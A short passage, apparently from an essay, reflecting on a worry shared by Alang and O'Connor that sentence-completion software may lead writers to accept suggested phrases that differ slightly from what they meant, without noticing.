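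This sharpens the worry Alang and O'Connor share about software that finishes sentences. O'Connor asks himself whether a suggested phrase is what he meant to say, and whether he would have thought of it alone. A writer who was about to type "forward to it" loses nothing by accepting the suggestion. Another writer, who had something slightly different in mind, might accept it only because it was there. The two emails would be identical, and the second writer might not notice the change.
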